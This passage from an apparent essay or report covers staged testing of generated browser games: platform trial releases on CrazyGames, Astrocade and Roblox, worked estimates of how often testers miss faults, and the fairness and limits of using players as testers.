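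Several platforms already use the later stages. On CrazyGames, a site for browser games, staff play each submission before it is released to a limited audience. This release, called Basic Launch, lasts at least 7 days and continues until the game has had 500 plays, or for 21 days at most. The site then compares the game with others on playing time, next-day return visits and the share of visitors who start playing. For games that start or restart Basic Launch on or after November 23, 2026, the site also measures how often people click on a game's picture when they see it. It turns off advertising during the trial, partly to keep interruptions from distorting the results, according to CrazyGames' *Frequently Asked Questions*.

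Five hundred plays are barely enough for some of these comparisons. In its guide to the measures, CrazyGames says 10% to 15% of players return to strong games the next day. If a game's true next-day return rate is 12% and all 500 plays come from different people, the measured rate will fall below 10% about 8% of the time.

Developers can also change a game during the trial, and the changes go live immediately, so players may try a version that no reviewer has seen. Staff review the game again before its wide release. Multiplayer games that need a large audience may skip the limited release, although their balance and exploits are the hardest to judge without one.

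Astrocade, a platform for games that people make with AI, tests new games much faster. It shows each new game to a random sample of its worldwide audience and may delist one that fails to engage players in its first day or two (Astrocade, 2026). The company says its users publish thousands of games a day. *Astrocade hits 10M monthly players for its AI-assisted UGC casual games platform* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the platform had 10 million monthly players and 220 million sessions a month by October 2026.

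Random selection avoids the bias of beta tests, in which enthusiasts volunteer. Astrocade also gives creators a breakdown of session lengths to help them diagnose problems. Astrocade suggests that players who leave within 10 seconds probably had a slow download, while those who leave after 10 to 30 seconds may have faced a long tutorial or confusing controls. If few people play for more than two minutes, the game may lack progression or variety. Creators can test these guesses by changing one thing at a time. A day or two is enough to detect a game that nobody wants to start, but not to learn whether people would still enjoy a game in a month.

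### A month with 4,000 games

Suppose a developer's generator makes 4,000 games a month, about as many as Playgama counted in its index. The pass rates below are invented:

| Stage | Games entering | Games passing | Paid tester hours | Plays by the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | 4,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Play by AI agents | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Five newcomers, 12 minutes each | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 0 |
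| Limited release, 500 players each | 400 | 100 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Wide release, 20,000 players each | 100 | | 0 | 2,000,000 |

The playtests would occupy about six full-time testers, compared with 25 if people tested all 4,000 games. This saving is worthwhile only if the earlier stages reject the right games. The checklist in *AAAWorld* had a correlation of 0.17 with human ratings. If the AI agents' scores correlate with quality to the same degree, the best-scoring third of the 3,000 games will be only about 0.2 standard deviations better than the average. The developer would unknowingly reject many good games at this stage.

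The chance that nobody finds a given fault follows from the formula in the section on mathematics:

| Fault | Five testers miss it | 500 players miss it | 20,000 players miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confusing control that stops 30% of newcomers | 17% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| An exploit that one player in 1,000 finds | 99.5% | 61% | Almost 0% |
| An exploit that one player in 10,000 finds | 99.95% | 95% | 14% |

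Suppose each fault occurs in a tenth of the games, the faults don't affect which games pass, and the developer repairs a fault as soon as anyone finds it. Of the 100 games in wide release, about six will still have the more common exploit, nine or ten will have the rarer one, and almost none will have the confusing control. Players will then find nearly all the remaining exploits, but about one game will still have the rarer one. No stage will detect regret that takes a month to develop, because the limited release lasts only about a week.

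These figures are optimistic, because a player who finds an exploit may not report it. The developer can test each stage by planting known faults in some games and counting how many that stage catches. Leike recommends such tests for AI oversight, but warns that realistic faults are difficult to create.

A larger limited release would catch more faults, but for an even chance of finding the rarer exploit, each game would need the 6,900 players calculated earlier, or 2.8 million plays across the 400 games. That is more than the whole wide release, so a small limited release cannot reliably catch rare faults.

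### Players as unpaid testers

If each play in the limited release lasts three minutes, the public will spend 10,000 hours testing these games, ten times as long as the paid testers. Three quarters of that time will go to games that the developer then drops. Critics can fairly object that the developer has moved the burden of testing onto people who came to play.

A defender of limited releases can reply that some faults appear only in public use, so skipping a limited release would expose many more people to them. The developer can label a game as a trial and let people decline it. A player who dislikes a free browser game can leave within seconds, and the developer can withdraw it the same day.

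The reply is convincing for simple free games, but only if players are told about the trials and can refuse. Astrocade describes its trials to game creators but does not mention any notice to players. Small trials can also add up. If Astrocade's users published 3,000 games a day and it showed each to 500 people, trials would make up about a fifth of all sessions, and a frequent player would be a tester almost every day. Asking permission can distort the results (see the section on experiments), but that is a minor drawback for a game that only has to entertain.

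### Harm that a rollback cannot undo

Restoring an earlier version fixes the software but does not always undo the harm to its users. Blizzard could take back most of the gold players gained through the Diablo III bug because it had records of every transaction. But a developer cannot give back a year that someone spent playing compulsively, or make a child forget being harassed by a stranger.

Staged exposure suits a puzzle game with unfair levels, where the worst result is fifteen wasted minutes. It is less suitable when a game takes money, collects private information or lets strangers talk to each other. A developer can leave these features out of the trial, but then the trial provides no evidence about them. CrazyGames disables purchases during Basic Launch, which protects players' money, but any harm from spending can then appear only after the wide release.

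A platform can also release a game first to people who are less vulnerable. Roblox (2026), a platform for games made by its users, studies how players aged 16 and over use a new game, and monitors their reports, before making it available to younger players. It also excludes some kinds of games, including social hangouts, from children's accounts by default. Older players may reveal scams or sexual content, but their behavior is weak evidence of whether a nine-year-old will find a game frightening or hard to stop playing.

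Creators can also bypass part of this process. In an update on the global launch of the children's accounts, Roblox (2026) introduced a review that takes up to 48 hours and requires a refundable deposit of 100,000 Robux, its virtual currency. A game that passes can reach children without first attracting the required number of highly engaged players. Roblox holds these games to the same content standards, but the review replaces evidence from use, and the deposit does not make the review any more likely to reveal a harm that appears only when many people play together.

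Leike and colleagues point out that a system must learn to avoid unacceptable outcomes without first causing them. A limited release can reveal a harm only by causing it. If a feature seriously and permanently harms one player in 10,000, a trial with 500 players will probably harm nobody, so the developer won't discover the problem, but a release to a million players would harm about 100. A larger trial would be more likely to detect the harm because it would be more likely to cause it. The developer therefore needs evidence from expert review, simulation or similar products before anyone uses such a feature, and should leave it out if that evidence is too weak.
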